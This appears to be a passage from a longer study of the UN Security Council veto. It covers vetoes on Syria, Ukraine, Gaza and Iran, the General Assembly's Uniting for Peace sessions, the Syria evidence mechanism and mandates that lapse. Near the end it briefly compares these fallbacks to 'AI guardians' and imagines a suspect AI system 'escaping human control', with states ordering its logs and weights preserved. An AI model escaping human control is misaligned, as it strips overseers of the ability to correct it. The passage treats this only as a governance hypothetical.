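None of the vetoed drafts would have authorised an attack on Syria, so the vetoes did not directly stop a military intervention. It is also unlikely that nine members would have voted for one. In *The Politics of Peace Enforcement*, Whidden (2025) examines why the Council has authorised coercive measures in only eight atrocity situations since 2005, when all UN members accepted a responsibility to protect populations from mass atrocities. She argues that such measures are ruled out when the perpetrator is a permanent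 member or another nuclear power. In most other cases, the Council authorises them only if more than 1,000 people have died, UN officials have described the violence as atrocity crimes, and a regional organisation has requested or endorsed intervention. The perpetrator must also have no ally among the permanent members.

Libya met these conditions in 2011. Syria failed two of them, because Assad had Russia's protection and regional governments condemned the violence without backing an intervention. Removing Russia's veto would not have supplied that regional backing. However, eight positive cases are few for a theory with this many conditions, and "ally" can be read broadly or narrowly. Whidden counts Sudan in 2006 among the interventions, although China was a major buyer of Sudanese oil. China abstained on the resolution that approved a UN force for Darfur, and Sudan's government then refused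 to admit the force.

The vetoes more plausibly limited international investigations and prosecutions. In 2014 a veto blocked the referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court, which thirteen members had supported. The referral would have given prosecutors jurisdiction they otherwise lacked, though it might not have shortened the war. The Council had referred Darfur to the court in 2005, and Sudan's president stayed in power until 2019. In the autumn of 2017 Russia also ended an international inquiry into who had used chemical weapons in Syria by vetoing three attempts within a month to extend it.

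The Council could still act on Syria when the United States and Russia agreed. In September 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus and a threat of American air strikes, the two governments negotiated a plan to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons, and the Council adopted it unanimously. When they disagreed, outside powers used force without the Council's authorisation. Russia began bombing Assad's opponents in 2015 at his invitation. The United States struck Syrian government targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. The UN's human rights office estimated that the war killed more than 306,000 civilians in its first ten years. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, also without Council authorisation.

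### Ukraine, where the attacker had a veto

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, while its ambassador was chairing the Council. The next day the Council voted on a draft requiring Russia to stop fighting and withdraw. Its sponsors had softened the language to win China's abstention. Eleven members voted in favour, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. On 30 September ten members supported a second draft, which rejected Russia's attempt to annex four Ukrainian regions, and Russia vetoed that too.

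In Russia's war against Ukraine, the threat came from a member that could block the response to it. Stalin and Roosevelt had negotiated over this situation, and it is also the hardest one for AI guardians. The veto's effect on the war is less clear. On 16 March 2022 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ordered Russia by thirteen votes to two to suspend its military operations. The order was legally binding and no state could veto it, but Russia ignored it. Russia would probably have ignored a Council resolution with similar wording too.

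Mandatory sanctions would have been a more serious loss for Russia. Western governments imposed their own, but China and India were free to go on buying Russian oil. A Council without a veto could have ordered every UN member to stop, but it probably would not have done so. The September draft contained no sanctions and still received only one vote more than the minimum, with Brazil and India abstaining. China might also have refused to comply.

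The veto had a more visible effect on what the Council eventually said. In February 2025 the United States proposed a resolution that called for a swift end to the war without naming an aggressor. European members proposed amendments, and Russia vetoed two of them. The Council then adopted the resolution, with Russia voting in favor and Britain, France and three other European members abstaining.

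### Gaza, where a permanent member shielded an ally

On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. By September 2025 Israel's response had killed more than 65,000 people in Gaza, according to the territory's health ministry. Over those two years, permanent members blocked eight draft resolutions on the war.

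| Date | Sponsor | For | Against | Abstaining | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Brazil | 12 | 1 | 2 | United States |
| 25 October 2023 | United States | 10 | 3 | 2 | China, Russia |
| 8 December 2023 | United Arab Emirates | 13 | 1 | 1 | United States |
| 20 February 2024 | Algeria | 13 | 1 | 1 | United States |
| 22 March 2024 | United States | 11 | 3 | 1 | China, Russia |
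| 20 November 2024 | Elected members | 14 | 1 | 0 | United States |
| 4 June 2025 | Elected members | 14 | 1 | 0 | United States |
| 18 September 2025 | Elected members | 14 | 1 | 0 | United States |

The first Brazilian draft called for pauses to let in aid, and the later drafts that the United States vetoed called for a ceasefire. American diplomats objected at various times that the texts did not condemn Hamas, did not recognise Israel's right to defend itself or did not make a ceasefire conditional on the release of the hostages. Russia and China complained that the American drafts avoided a clear demand for a ceasefire.

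A resolution that passed gives some idea of what these drafts might have achieved. On 25 March 2024 the United States abstained, and the Council demanded an immediate ceasefire for the rest of Ramadan, a little over two weeks, but the fighting continued. American officials called the resolution non-binding, which many other governments disputed. The same demand in December 2023 would probably have achieved no more unless the United States had also put pressure on Israel.

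That suggests American support for Israel mattered more than the American veto. The United States was Israel's largest arms supplier and would have kept that influence without a veto. The argument is weaker for measures that nobody put to a vote. Fourteen members were asking for a ceasefire, and the nine needed to pass a resolution might have agreed to an arms embargo or sanctions, which would have bound Israel's other suppliers. Proposing such measures was pointless because the United States was certain to veto them.

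The United States also gained control over the terms. In November 2025 the Council endorsed a ceasefire plan for Gaza that President Trump had proposed in September. The Council then gave the conflict less attention, holding seven meetings on it in the first half of 2026, down from 22 in the first half of 2025, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). On both Gaza and Ukraine, the Council eventually adopted the text that the veto-holder could accept.

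### The war with Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a joint bombing campaign against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first strikes. Iran retaliated against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases, and began attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz. By 6 March the war had killed more than 1,300 people in Iran, according to an Iranian figure cited in Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026).

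The Council voted on two drafts on 11 March. Bahrain's draft condemned Iran's strikes on its neighbours but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. It passed with thirteen votes. Russia and China had called it unbalanced but abstained. Russia's draft urged all sides to stop fighting immediately and named no country. It received four votes, with Latvia and the United States against and nine members abstaining. Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolution Urging Halt to Middle East Hostilities* (2026) wrongly describes the American vote as a veto. The United States would almost certainly have vetoed a resolution condemning the strikes that started the war.

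On 7 April Russia and China vetoed Bahrain's draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes how Bahrain revised the draft before the vote. The first version, circulated on 21 March, invoked Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement, and authorised states to use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open, with no end date. Russia and China objected that this would legitimise force without clear limits and ignored the causes of the crisis. Bahrain removed the reference to Chapter VII but kept the authorisation. France, supported by Greece, still wanted it restricted to defence, so Bahrain changed the wording to "all defensive means necessary". This did not settle the matter either, and Bahrain dropped the authorisation. The final draft only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant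 ships.

Ordinary disagreement, some of it from governments friendly to the Gulf states, therefore caused part of the retreat. France also has a veto, so it is hard to separate the effect of ordinary disagreement from that of a possible veto. Without any vetoes, Bahrain could probably have found nine votes for a narrow defensive authorisation, though perhaps not for its first version.

Russia and China argued that even the weakened text could be read as approving force. Their argument was strained, but the timing made it somewhat more plausible. Lederer and Amiri reported the vote on a day when Trump was warning that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if there was no deal with Iran. Bahrain's foreign minister said afterwards that the Council had "failed to shoulder its responsibility", according to Global Issues' *Security Council* (2026).

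Passing the final draft would have changed little, because states did not need the Council's encouragement to escort their own ships. The original authorisation might have mattered more, but several American allies had already said they would not join an operation to force the strait open. France was planning a mission that would begin only after the fighting had eased.

In May Bahrain and the United States tried again. Their draft called on Iran to cease its attacks in the strait, according to the UN's political affairs department (UN DPPA, 2026), and also dealt with clearing mines. The sponsors had it printed in final form and had apparently gathered 138 co-sponsors among the UN's members, but they never put it to a vote, because Russia and China objected and would probably have vetoed it. Security Council Report treats this as a case in which the threat of a veto was enough to stop a draft.

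Negotiations outside the Council then achieved what its drafts had not, at least for a time. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported a preliminary agreement on 15 June. By 8 July it was close to collapse, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery*. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported a further truce in August but no lasting settlement. The Russian and Chinese vetoes in September concerned a panel monitoring the older sanctions on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*), and neither country had vetoed a ceasefire.

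### Does the veto prevent great-power war?

Security Council Report calls the veto a "safety valve" that may prevent conflict between the permanent members, and preventing such conflict was one of the two reasons for creating it in 1945. Without the veto, a majority of the Council might one day authorise an attack on a nuclear power, or on a country that a nuclear power would defend. A nuclear war could kill more people than all the conflicts in this section combined, so a rule that made such a war even slightly less likely might be worth much inaction elsewhere.

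In these cases the veto was rarely needed to prevent war between permanent members. No nuclear power was likely to go to war over Rwanda. The drafts on Syria and Gaza did not authorise attacks on anyone. Only Bahrain's first draft on Hormuz proposed authorising force against a permanent member's partner. By then the United States was already bombing Iran, and neither Russia nor China had entered the war.

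Even Ukraine, seemingly the best case for the argument, does not support it well. An authorisation to fight Russia could have been catastrophic, but other states did not need one. The Charter lets them help a country defend itself against an armed attack, so NATO could lawfully have sent aircraft to protect Ukraine's skies in March 2022. Its members refused because they feared a war with Russia. They would have feared Russia's nuclear weapons just as much if the Council had authorised intervention, since an authorisation permits states to fight but in practice does not compel them to.

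The expected vetoes did not keep NATO and Russia apart in Kosovo. In June 1999, Russian troops reached the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO troops did. NATO's American commander, Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runway to keep out Russian reinforcements. The British general on the ground, Michael Jackson, refused, telling Clark that he would not start the Third World War for him. If there was a serious danger that week, Jackson's judgement did more to avert it than the Council's voting rule did.

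Korea provides better evidence for the veto's defenders. The Soviet boycott of 1950 let the Council recommend military help for South Korea against the Soviet Union's ally in the North. An American-led force under the UN flag later fought Chinese troops, and Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. A Soviet veto would have denied the operation the UN's name and perhaps some of its contributors. It might not have prevented the war, though, because President Truman had ordered American air and naval forces into action before the Council acted.

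It is hard to credit the veto with preventing a third world war, because nuclear weapons, alliances, trade and the memory of 1945 were present over much the same period. Here too, there is no Council without a veto for comparison.

A long peace is weak evidence that the veto prevents general war between great powers if such wars are rare anyway. Suppose the chance of one would be 1 per cent a year without the veto, and the veto halves it. The chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without such a war is then 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 per cent, without the veto and 0.995⁸¹, or about 67 per cent, with it. The peace is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the veto halves the risk as if it does nothing. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now put the odds at about 60 to 40 in favour of the veto halving the risk.

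## How the General Assembly has acted when the Council was blocked

While the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in 1950, the Council recommended military help for South Korea and asked the United States to appoint a commander. The boycott ended on 1 August, when the Soviet ambassador returned to take his turn as president. Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace* (2013) records that the Soviet Union then vetoed two drafts on Korea in September and a third on 30 November, after China had sent in its army. The American-led force went on fighting because the Council had already authorised it, and only a new decision could have revoked that authorisation.

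The American government could not count on another Soviet boycott, so its secretary of state, Dean Acheson, proposed letting the General Assembly take up matters on which the Council was stuck. The Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5. The resolution applies when "lack of unanimity of the permanent members" keeps the Council from dealing with a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including armed force if someone has already broken the peace.

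The Soviet Union objected that this gave the Assembly powers that the Charter reserves for the Council. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) describes the resolution as a procedure for using powers the Assembly already had. That reading seems better, since the Assembly could make recommendations before 1950 and still cannot give orders.

The Assembly first used the resolution during the Korean War. The Council removed Korea from its agenda, a procedural step that the Soviet Union could not veto. On 1 February 1951, the Assembly found that China had committed aggression and called on states to assist the UN force. According to Security Council Report, this is the only time the Assembly has recommended military force under Uniting for Peace. Scholars disagree about whether the Assembly was authorising anything new or only endorsing what the Council had recommended the previous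 summer. Either way, the troops were already in Korea, so the case doesn't show that an Assembly vote can raise an army. The 1950 resolution had asked every member to keep some troops ready for UN service, but few governments offered any.

### From a veto to a recommendation

The procedure can begin once a veto, or in the usual view the threat of one, has stopped the Council from acting. Any nine Council members can then call an emergency special session of the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the call. A majority of the UN's members, now 97 of 193, can also call one. The session can open within 24 hours. Speed mattered more in 1950, when the Assembly usually met only from September to December.

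A recommendation needs the votes of two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which excludes those that abstain. A resolution can therefore pass with the support of a minority of UN members. In December 2003 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on the barrier that Israel was building in the West Bank. United Nations voting records show 90 votes in favour, 8 against and 74 abstentions. The 90 supporters were fewer than half of the UN's 191 members but cast 92 per cent of the votes that counted.

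When the Council is blocked, the Assembly can recommend action, but no state has to follow its recommendations. Many lawyers also hold that an Assembly recommendation cannot make an otherwise illegal use of force lawful.

The Assembly can adjourn an emergency session and resume it years later without waiting for another veto. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 2004, and the sessions on Palestine and Ukraine have both continued this way.

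### Suez and Hungary, November 1956

Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956 under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal after Egypt nationalised it. The next day Britain and France vetoed an American draft calling on Israel to withdraw, and then a Soviet one. The Council voted 7 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to call an emergency session of the Assembly. Early on 2 November the Assembly voted 64 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to call for a ceasefire and a withdrawal.

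On 4 November Soviet forces attacked Budapest to crush an uprising against Hungary's communist government. The Soviet Union vetoed an American draft resolution calling on it to stop. The Council then called a second emergency session of the Assembly, which told the Soviet Union that same day to withdraw, by 50 votes to 8 with 15 abstentions. Both resolutions passed under the same procedure, within three days of each other, and with far more than the required two-thirds.

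Britain and France stopped fighting at midnight on 6 November and had left Egypt by 22 December. United Nations University's *1st emergency special session* (2024) says they withdrew within a week of the first resolution, but only the ceasefire came that quickly. On 24 November the Assembly noted with regret that all the British troops and two-thirds of the French troops were still in Egypt.

The Soviet Union ignored the Assembly and installed a new Hungarian government, which refused to admit UN observers. The Assembly then appointed a five-country committee to investigate, but it was also shut out of Hungary. United Nations University's *Special Committee* (2024) describes how the committee instead held hearings abroad with refugees and opposition figures and published its report in June 1957. The report was useful to historians, but it came seven months after the uprising had failed.

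The main difference between the two cases was that the United States could hurt Britain without much harm to itself. The British government was defending a fixed exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. Britain was earning more abroad than it spent, but traders were betting on a devaluation, and according to an IMF account (2001), the Bank of England had to use up its dollar reserves to hold the rate. Britain needed to borrow from the IMF, and the United States could block the loan. George Humphrey, the American treasury secretary, told the British that they would get no financial help until they announced a withdrawal. On 3 December they confirmed that their troops would leave without delay, and a week later the IMF agreed to make about $1.3 billion available.

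That sequence is good evidence that American financial pressure caused the withdrawal. The ceasefire of 6 November is harder to explain. According to Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)*, Soviet leaders had threatened to intervene and to retaliate against London and Paris with weapons of mass destruction. The British public was divided over the war. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, reportedly told colleagues that Britain had lost £100 million of its reserves in a week, about three times the true figure, so fear of a financial crisis may have mattered more than the crisis itself. France had arranged its own IMF credit before the invasion and was more willing to go on, but could not continue without Britain.

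The Assembly gave Britain and France a way to leave. They had claimed to be intervening to separate Egypt and Israel, and they said they would go once a UN force could do that job. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, proposed such a force, and the Assembly approved the idea on 4 November by 57 votes to none. This was the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. Its first units reached Egypt in mid-November, and it grew to about 6,000 troops, none from permanent members of the Council.

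The United States could still have withheld the money without the Assembly's vote, but Britain would probably have left in greater disorder. Without American pressure, the 64 votes on Suez would probably have achieved little more than the 50 on Hungary. Israel's slower withdrawal fits this explanation. According to UN Peacekeeping's history, the Assembly pressed Israel to withdraw in six resolutions between 2 November and 2 February. Israel completed its withdrawal in March 1957, after President Eisenhower had threatened to support sanctions and had backed Israel's right to use the Strait of Tiran, its sea route to the south.

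The UN force also depended on Egypt's permission, because the Assembly cannot impose troops on a country. Israel never allowed it on the Israeli side of the line. In May 1967 Egypt told the force to leave, and the Six-Day War began on 5 June, before the last peacekeepers had gone.

### The Congo and the refusal to pay

In July 1960 the Council, with Soviet support, sent a UN force to the newly independent Congo, where Belgium had landed troops. By September the Congo's leaders were fighting one another for power. Colonel Joseph Mobutu, backed by the West, removed Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba, whom the Soviet Union favoured. The Soviet Union now regarded the UN force as an instrument of the West and vetoed a draft resolution to strengthen the force's role.

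The Council called an emergency session of the Assembly by eight votes to two, with one abstention. On 20 September the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to take "vigorous action" to restore order and asked states not to send military aid to the Congolese factions. The vote was 70 to none, with the Soviet Union among eleven abstainers. The Assembly thus kept a mission going, and arguably widened its task, after a permanent member had turned against the mission. United Nations University's *United Nations Operation in the Congo* (2024) notes that the Council resumed work on the crisis after Lumumba's murder in January 1961 and authorised the mission to use force, if necessary, to prevent a civil war.

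The Soviet Union could not veto the Assembly's resolution, but it refused to pay for the Congo force, which at its peak had nearly 20,000 troops and cost more each year than the UN's regular budget. France also refused to pay for the Congo force, and the Soviet Union refused to pay for the force in Egypt. Both countries argued that the Assembly had no right to charge members for military operations that only the Council could order.

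The Assembly asked the International Court whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which the Charter lets the Assembly divide among all members. In July 1962 the Court said they were, by nine votes to five. It reasoned that the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary", which leaves some responsibility to others. Only the Council can order coercive action, but the Assembly can recommend measures to settle a dangerous situation and can organise a peacekeeping force if the host country consents. United Nations University's *United Nations Emergency Force* (2024) treats the opinion as the main legal support for Assembly peacekeeping.

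The opinion was advisory, and the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay. Under the Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. The Soviet Union had reached that limit by late 1964, and the United States wanted to enforce the rule. Other governments feared that the Soviet Union would leave the UN. To avoid deciding whether the Soviet Union could still vote, the Assembly held no votes for almost all of its 1964–65 session and passed only measures that nobody opposed.

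In August 1965 the United States announced that it would no longer insist on the penalty, but that it would claim the same freedom to withhold payment if it had strong reasons. Powerful members had in effect gained a financial veto over peacekeeping, though it was weaker than the Council veto because other states could make up the money. The Assembly had authorised one more armed force, in West New Guinea in 1962, and the parties to the dispute, Indonesia and the Netherlands, had agreed to share its cost. Since then, the Council has authorised the UN's armed peacekeeping forces.

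### The thirteen uses

United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* lists thirteen uses of Uniting for Peace. Some lists have eleven or twelve because they end earlier, or omit Korea or 1971, when the Assembly was already in session and did not need an emergency session. In the table, "Council" means that Council members referred the matter, and "Assembly" means that the UN's wider membership took it up.

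| Use | Vetoes that led to it | Called by | Main target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–51 | Soviet | Assembly | China | Finding of aggression; war continued until 1953 |
| Suez, 1956 | British, French | Council | Britain, France, Israel | Withdrawal and first UN force |
| Hungary, 1956 | Soviet | Council | Soviet Union | Ignored; inquiry held abroad |
| Lebanon and Jordan, 1958 | Soviet | Council | United States, Britain | Troops left within three months |
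| Congo, 1960 | Soviet | Council | States arming the factions | UN force continued |
| Six-Day War, 1967 | None | Assembly | Israel | Israel kept its new measures in Jerusalem |
| East Pakistan, 1971 | Soviet | Council | India, Pakistan | War continued until Pakistan's surrender |
| Afghanistan, 1980 | Soviet | Council | Soviet Union | Troops stayed until 1989 |
| Palestine, 1980–82 | American | Assembly | Israel | Occupation continued |
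| Namibia, 1981 | American, British, French | Assembly | South Africa | Occupation continued until a later settlement |
| Golan Heights, 1982 | American | Council | Israel | Annexation continued |
| Palestine, since 1997 | American | Assembly | Israel | Court opinion, damage register, wider Palestinian rights |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Russian | Council | Russia | Condemnation, damage register |

The Assembly got most of what it asked for at Suez, in Lebanon and Jordan, and in the Congo. All three cases date from 1960 or earlier, when the United States could usually assemble a majority and was willing to back the result with its own money or diplomacy. These successes were uneven. In 1958 the Americans and British were ready to withdraw once Lebanon had chosen a new president, and the Arab states had drafted a text so widely acceptable that the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

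In the later cases the target was a superpower or had the support of one, and no other state was prepared to force it to comply. On 7 December 1971, 104 members voted to call on India and Pakistan to stop fighting. India, which had Soviet support, fought on for nine days and won. Uniting for Peace lets a majority of members call for action after a veto, but states that want more than a statement have to supply the troops, money or pressure themselves.

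The record is poor partly because of which disputes reach the Assembly. They get there because a permanent member cared enough to block Council action, and a recommendation is least likely to work in such disputes. The table also cannot show whether the Soviet Union would have stayed in Afghanistan even longer if 104 states had not voted against it in January 1980.

Calling a session is also a political choice. United Nations University notes that nobody called one over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 or the war in Syria, though each arguably met the conditions. Whether the Council or the wider membership calls a session also reflects alliances. Six of the Council's eight referrals came after Soviet or Russian vetoes, while the four emergency sessions called by the wider membership were all aimed at Western governments or their partners. The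 Soviet Union requested the first of these four in 1967 without citing Uniting for Peace, which it had called illegal for seventeen years.

### Palestine and Ukraine

The Assembly's longest emergency session began in April 1997, after the United States had vetoed two draft resolutions on an Israeli settlement in East Jerusalem and Qatar had asked the Assembly to meet. The Assembly has resumed it many times since, often after another American veto. The session on Ukraine began on 28 February 2022, three days after Russia's first veto on the invasion. It was the first the Security Council had called in forty years.

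| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Demand that Israel stop building the West Bank barrier | 144 | 4 | 12 |
| December 2003 | Request for a court opinion on the barrier | 90 | 8 | 74 |
| December 2006 | Register of damage caused by the barrier | 162 | 7 | 7 |
| December 2017 | Status of Jerusalem | 128 | 9 | 35 |
| December 2023 | Ceasefire in Gaza | 153 | 10 | 23 |
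| September 2024 | Demand that Israel end its occupation within a year | 124 | 14 | 43 |
| December 2024 | Permanent ceasefire in Gaza | 158 | 9 | 13 |
| March 2022 | Demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| April 2022 | Suspension of Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| October 2022 | Rejection of Russia's annexations | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| November 2022 | Reparations and a register of damage | 94 | 14 | 73 |
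| February 2025 | Ukraine's text on ending the war | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| December 2025 | Return of Ukrainian children | 91 | 12 | 57 |

Many governments will condemn an action but hesitate to attach a consequence to it. Between October and December 2003, support fell by 54 votes when the Assembly moved from telling Israel to stop building the West Bank barrier to asking the International Court of Justice whether it was legal. In 2022 more than 140 members rejected Russia's invasion and its annexations, but only 94 voted for reparations. The register of damage for the barrier is an exception, perhaps because the Court had already given its opinion and a register commits nobody to paying. Support for Ukraine's February 2025 text fell partly because the United States, which had helped lead the earlier majorities, voted against it.

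Israel and the United States both rejected the Assembly's central demands. In July 2004, the International Court of Justice found by fourteen votes to one that the barrier's route through occupied territory was illegal, but Israel kept most of it. In December 2017, 128 members declared that decisions changing the status of Jerusalem had no legal effect, and the United States moved its embassy there five months later. Dawn's *Vetoing peace* (2023) noted that over three-quarters of the UN's members had backed the December 2023 vote for a ceasefire in Gaza. The war continued for nearly two more years. Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine after the Assembly's March 2022 vote.

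The emergency special sessions produced results where the Assembly could act by itself. The Assembly elects the members of the Human Rights Council, so Russia lost its seat on the day the Assembly voted to suspend it. In May 2024 the Assembly extended Palestine's rights in its own meetings, including the right to sit among the member states in alphabetical order and to introduce proposals. It could not make Palestine a full member, because that requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where the United States had vetoed one the month before.

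The registers of damage fall between these symbolic and practical results. The UN office that records damage from the West Bank barrier has collected tens of thousands of claims but cannot award compensation. For Ukraine, the Assembly only recommended that states create a register. Six months later the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, set one up in The Hague, and in December 2025 more than thirty governments signed a treaty to create a commission that would decide the claims. The Ukrainian register has advanced further because a group of well-funded governments took it over. Neither register can make the state that caused the damage pay for it.

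The Assembly can also convene governments. Security Council Report traces the July 2025 conference on a Palestinian state to an Assembly resolution, and in September 142 members endorsed the conference's declaration, which proposed a temporary stabilisation mission for Gaza. However, Just Security's *From Peacekeepers to Naval Convoys* explained that the governments proposed a mission that the Council would authorise, even though the Council was deadlocked. They were not yet ready to have the Assembly send one itself.

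### The Syria evidence mechanism

The Assembly has achieved some of its more useful results without Uniting for Peace. Larry Johnson, a former UN legal official cited by Security Council Report, argues that the procedure is no longer necessary. The Assembly now meets throughout the year, and in practice it makes recommendations on conflicts while the Council is dealing with them. An emergency session may draw more attention, but it gives the Assembly no extra authority.

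Syria is the best example. Repeated vetoes had kept the Council from referring the war there to the International Criminal Court or taking other strong measures. On 21 December 2016, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body that would collect and preserve evidence of the worst crimes. Russia argued that the Assembly had no power to create a prosecutorial body for a country that had not consented to it.

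The mechanism gathers material from witnesses, governments and private investigators, analyses it, and prepares files for courts that have jurisdiction. It cannot indict or arrest anyone. Some countries allow their own courts to try grave crimes committed abroad by foreigners, under a principle called universal jurisdiction, and the United States Institute of Peace describes how investigations authorised by the Assembly can support such trials. The Syrian mechanism has supplied material to prosecutors in more than a dozen countries. Its staff could not work inside Syria while Assad ruled, so it relied on evidence that others had copied or taken out of the country.

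The mechanism protected nobody from attack, and most suspects remained out of reach. But it preserved evidence that could otherwise have been lost, which kept prosecutions possible until the political situation changed. Its head visited Damascus within weeks of Assad's fall in December 2024. The Assembly also created a second body, in June 2023, to find out what had happened to Syria's missing people.

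A similar fallback might work for AI guardians. If one guardian vetoed an intervention against a suspect AI system, a wider group of states could still order the preservation of the system's logs and a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This would not stop a system already escaping human control. It would also depend on access to the evidence. Investigators can collect testimony from refugees abroad, but the only copy of a system's logs may be on its backer's servers.

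### Could the Assembly keep a mission that the Council has ended?

On 30 October 2026 a Russian veto ended the UN's 35-year-old mission in Western Sahara. Morocco controls most of the territory, which an independence movement, the Polisario Front, also claims. UN observers monitored the ceasefire line, reported violations and kept both sides in contact, work that became more important after the ceasefire broke down in 2020. In *Beyond the Veto* (2026), Gaston argues that the Assembly should use its own authority to preserve these functions. She notes that some people fear the debate about peacekeeping is heading towards how to end peacekeeping, and she thinks the Assembly can shape that debate by acting on cases like this one.

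United Nations University's *Could the General Assembly authorize peacekeepers to address ongoing crises?* describes several precedents. The Assembly gave new tasks to Council missions in Lebanon in 1958 and the Congo in 1960, and the Council later accepted both changes. In the 1990s, a special office backed by the Assembly took over the work of a lapsed Council mission in Afghanistan. The Assembly has also created civilian missions, such as one that monitored human rights in Guatemala. It can do all this in an ordinary session without the Council's permission.

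These precedents show that the Assembly can create or adjust a mission, but none closely matches Western Sahara. In Lebanon and the Congo, the Council's missions still existed when the Assembly acted. The closest case came in 1963, when the Assembly paid for a reduced force to stay in the Congo for six more months. But the Council had set no end date for that force, and no permanent member had vetoed its renewal. United Nations University says the International Court approved this extension, but the Court gave its opinion in July 1962, more than a year before the extension. The Court has therefore never ruled on whether the Assembly may continue a mission after a veto has ended it.

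The Assembly could avoid part of that problem by creating a new mission with its own name and mandate. Russia might still object that this reversed its veto. The Court's 1962 reasoning answers that objection fairly well, since unarmed or lightly armed observers who are present by consent are not enforcing anything. Russia's veto removed the Council's authority for the old mission, but it did not order states to keep observers out of Western Sahara.

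Consent is a more practical obstacle. The UN does not recognise Morocco as sovereign over Western Sahara, but observers could hardly work there without Morocco's agreement and the Polisario Front's cooperation. The American draft that Russia vetoed would have made Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan rule the "only basis" for further negotiations. Morocco might prefer no mission to one whose mandate dropped that language, while the Polisario Front, which wants a vote on independence, would have reason to refuse a mandate that kept it.

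The mission would also need funding. The Assembly approves peacekeeping budgets and could charge the cost to all members, as the 1962 opinion allows, but since the 1965 settlement it has had no reliable way to collect from a major power that refuses. The UN is already short of money, which Security Council Report says is reducing what it can spend on peace operations. Russia's share of peacekeeping costs is only a few per cent, so its refusal would matter little. The United States is responsible for about a quarter, and it might not want to fund a mission without the terms it had tried to write into the Council's mandate. Leaving Morocco's plan out of an Assembly resolution could therefore win more votes but lose the mission its largest contributor.

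## How expiring mandates and snapback clauses change what a veto does

The General Assembly has to consider rescuing the observer mission in Western Sahara only because the mission's mandate had an end date. If the Council had given it an open-ended mandate, Russia's veto would have kept it in place.

A veto preserves the default outcome, which is whatever happens if the Council decides nothing. A single veto therefore ends protection that needs renewal, but keeps protection that continues until the Council lifts it.

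| Arrangement | If the Council decides nothing | What one veto can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observers in Western Sahara, 2026 | The mission ends | End the mission |
| Aid across Syria's borders, 2023 | The authorisation ends | End the authorisation |
| Sanctions on North Korea | They continue | Keep the sanctions |
| Panel monitoring those sanctions, 2024 | The panel ends | End the panel |
| Sanctions on Iraq, 1990–2003 | They continue | Keep the sanctions |
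| Lifted sanctions on Iran, September 2025 | They return | Bring the sanctions back |
| Panel monitoring the restored sanctions, 2026 | The panel ends | End the panel |

The default also affects what members will agree to before a vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, 1978) models a similar problem. If voters reject a school budget, spending falls back to a fixed amount, and the lower that amount, the larger the budget the board can get them to accept.

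The same reasoning applies to a permanent member. Suppose most of the Council wants an aid programme of size 10 and one permanent member wants size 2. If the programme lapses without a decision, the member will accept anything up to size 4, because 4 and 0 are equally far from 2. If the programme instead continues at size 10 by default, the majority can keep it at that size by doing nothing. The member's preferences and veto are the same in both cases, but the programme is at least two and a half times as large in the second.

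### The end of the mission in Western Sahara

In October 2025 the Council renewed the mission for a year with eleven votes in favour and none against. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and Algeria did not take part (United Nations, 2025). The American draft of 30 October 2026 also received eleven votes in favour. The main difference was that Russia voted against it instead of abstaining, which was enough to end a 35-year-old mission.

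Russia objected that the draft decided the territory's future in Morocco's favour, and its delegate called the vote "a life-saving veto, so to speak", according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026). Lederer reported that the draft would have closed the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and created a political one, while Gaston describes a renamed mission lasting another year. On either account, the UN would have stayed for at least six more months.

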